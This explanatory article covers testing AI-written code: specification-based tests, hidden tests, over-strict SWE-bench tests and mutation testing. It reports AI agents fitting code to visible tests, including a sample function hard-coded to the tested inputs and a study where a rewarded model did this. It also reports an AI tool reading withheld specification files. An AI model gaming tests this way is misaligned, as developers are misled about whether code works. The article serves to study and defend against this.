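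Tests written from descriptions caught more faults than the other tests did, probably because of differences in the expected results. Nearly all the sets of tests ran more than 90% of the lines of code, so missed lines don't explain the gap. Tests written from descriptions often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests, so the other tests must often have triggered a fault and still passed. However, the researchers did not check the expected results directly.

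A catch rate of 25% is still poor, partly because for each task the researchers chose the wrong program that was hardest to catch with the existing tests. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a written specification. A person still needs to check the expected results, for example by approving or rejecting them as TiCoder's users do.

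An imperfect description can still help. When Konstantinou and colleagues made descriptions vaguer, tests written from them alone still caught 10.6 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with both the original description and the code. But a test cannot check a requirement that the description leaves out and the model doesn't infer, such as the limit of one underscore in the exercise about joined letters.

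### Specifications as a gate

Teams can also require code to pass tests written in advance before it goes forward. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, compared this with AI review in three small experiments, each with five Python functions and one planted bug per function. He wrote the specifications as scenarios that a computer can run. One might state that when a list of ten items is split into pages of five, the second page must hold the last five items. AI models reviewed the same functions without the scenarios, five times each.

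The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all five bugs in every review. In the second, the code broke conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of these bugs every time and one in four of five reviews, but never noticed that a function for interest rates used the wrong kind of interpolation. The third experiment used four AI reviewers from different suppliers. They all missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 reviews. In another function, the bug swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped values were the official rule.

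The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman had written them to target bugs whose location he already knew, so this result is weak evidence of how many bugs an ordinary specification would catch. The reviews are more informative, because they suggest that a model can miss a rule it doesn't know or remembers wrongly, even when the code is short. In the first run of the second experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions. Zietsman removed those statements because they gave Claude something to compare the code with. A written specification may therefore be useful for AI review as well as for testing.

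The gate works only if someone knows the rules well enough to write them down as a specification. Zietsman acknowledges that the specification itself can be wrong, in which case passing the gate makes the mistake look correct.

### Code fitted to its tests

The formula for the chance of passing tests assumes that nobody chose the code because it passed them. Suppose a system keeps generating programs until one passes all 34 tests, then shows the developer only that one. If every program is wrong on 10% of inputs, each has only a 2.8% chance of passing. But the chance that at least one of 100 programs will pass is 94%, assuming their faults are independent.

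An agent that reads the failing tests and edits its code can reach a perfect score more directly. In the extreme case, it writes code that recognises the tested inputs:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total == 20:
        return 4
    return 0
```

This function passes the two earlier tests, which use totals of 60 and 20, but gives free delivery on orders with any other total. A reviewer would notice this trick, but milder versions can look like ordinary code. This happened after Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests.

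Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem long before chat assistants existed. They call a wrong repair that passes all its tests "plausible" or "overfitting", terms that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces to work by Qi, Smith and their colleagues. Recent measurements mostly use SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects that uses each project's own tests to check repairs.

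*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted repairs that passed a test the AI had written but failed the project's tests. The rate was 17% to 26% for SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its steps, and 4% to 5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The fixed procedure may have checked repairs better, but the two systems differ in other ways.

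In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that another AI tool had generated, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the project's tests. GPT-4o's failure rate was 33.0%. The paper calls this overfitting, but nobody had yet revised the repairs to pass the generated tests, so weak tests alone could explain these figures. Some of the 50 repairs may also have been correct, because SWE-bench's tests sometimes reject correct code.

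All three models in these two studies are well over a year old, so the rates don't describe current agents. In the 2026 BOBA study, some failed attempts had passed the project's own tests. This suggests that the problem still exists, but these attempts don't show how often agents fit their code to the tests.

The usual remedy is to withhold some tests until the code is finished. If the withheld tests use different inputs and come from someone who understands the specification, code that only fits the visible tests is likely to fail them. The agent must not have access to the withheld tests, which takes some care to ensure when it can open files. In Zietsman's third experiment, Google's Gemini tool read the specification files before answering, and he had to run the tool again without access to them.

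Withheld tests also lose their value with use. If a developer tells the agent which ones failed and asks for another attempt, the agent can fit the next version to those tests too. A team that expects several attempts needs fresh tests for the final check.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail correct code, usually because it accepts only one of several solutions that the specification allows. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a problem in which a date field crashed on an invalid date. One repair stopped the crash by returning what the user had typed, as the field already did for other invalid dates. The repair failed because the test required different output.

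The study used a panel of judges to look for over-strict tests. The panel flagged 117 of the 500 problems (23%) in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for quality, and 258 of the 731 (35%) in the newer SWE-bench Pro. On problems whose status the researchers already knew, the panel flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those without. If those error rates apply to both benchmarks, the true shares are about the same as the flagged ones.

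In February 2026, OpenAI also reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and the other 362 may include more, so the estimate of 23% is plausible.

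Loosening a strict test may let wrong code through. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded existing repairs. Of the repairs that had failed only those tests, 61% now passed. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on problems that the judges had not flagged, 29% of such repairs passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong repairs that passed because the tests were weaker.

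Test writers need to try their tests on several correct programs as well as several wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that common benchmarks for AI-written tests check only that a test fails on the original faulty code and passes on one reference repair. A test can meet both conditions and still reject a different correct repair or accept a wrong one. When a test fails, the test itself may be wrong, so reviewers have to compare it with the specification before they blame the code.

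### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. It then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

One mutant of the correct delivery function would change `total >= 50` to `total > 50`. Both earlier tests pass on it, because delivery is still free for a total of £60 and still costs £4 for a total of £20. The surviving mutant shows that the tests need a case at exactly £50. Counting the lines that the tests run would not have revealed this gap, because both tests run the function's only line.

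Charoosaei and colleagues applied the method to the three Python libraries' own tests. The tests detected 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in the part of pandas they studied. Some of the undetected mutants may behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them. To find the others, the researchers had a model try to write a test that distinguished each undetected mutant from the original. It succeeded for 41% of the undetected mutants in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas, which means the libraries' tests had missed thousands of detectable faults.

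Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. The study produced 60,780 mutants for 145 changes, or about 420 per change. A developer also has to decide which surviving mutants matter. Mutants are small artificial edits, and they may not resemble the misunderstandings that cause real bugs.

A high mutation score is also less reassuring if the original code is wrong. Suppose the delivery function contains the faulty `total > 50`, and a model has copied its behavior into a test that expects a £4 charge at £50. A mutant with `total >= 50` would fail this test, and the tool would count that as a success, although the mutant is the correct program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* reports that mutation scores and coverage, the share of the code that tests run, are less reliable guides to finding existing bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly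 found that coverage measured on faulty code does not necessarily show whether tests will catch the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check expected results against the specification or the description of the change, not the current code's output.
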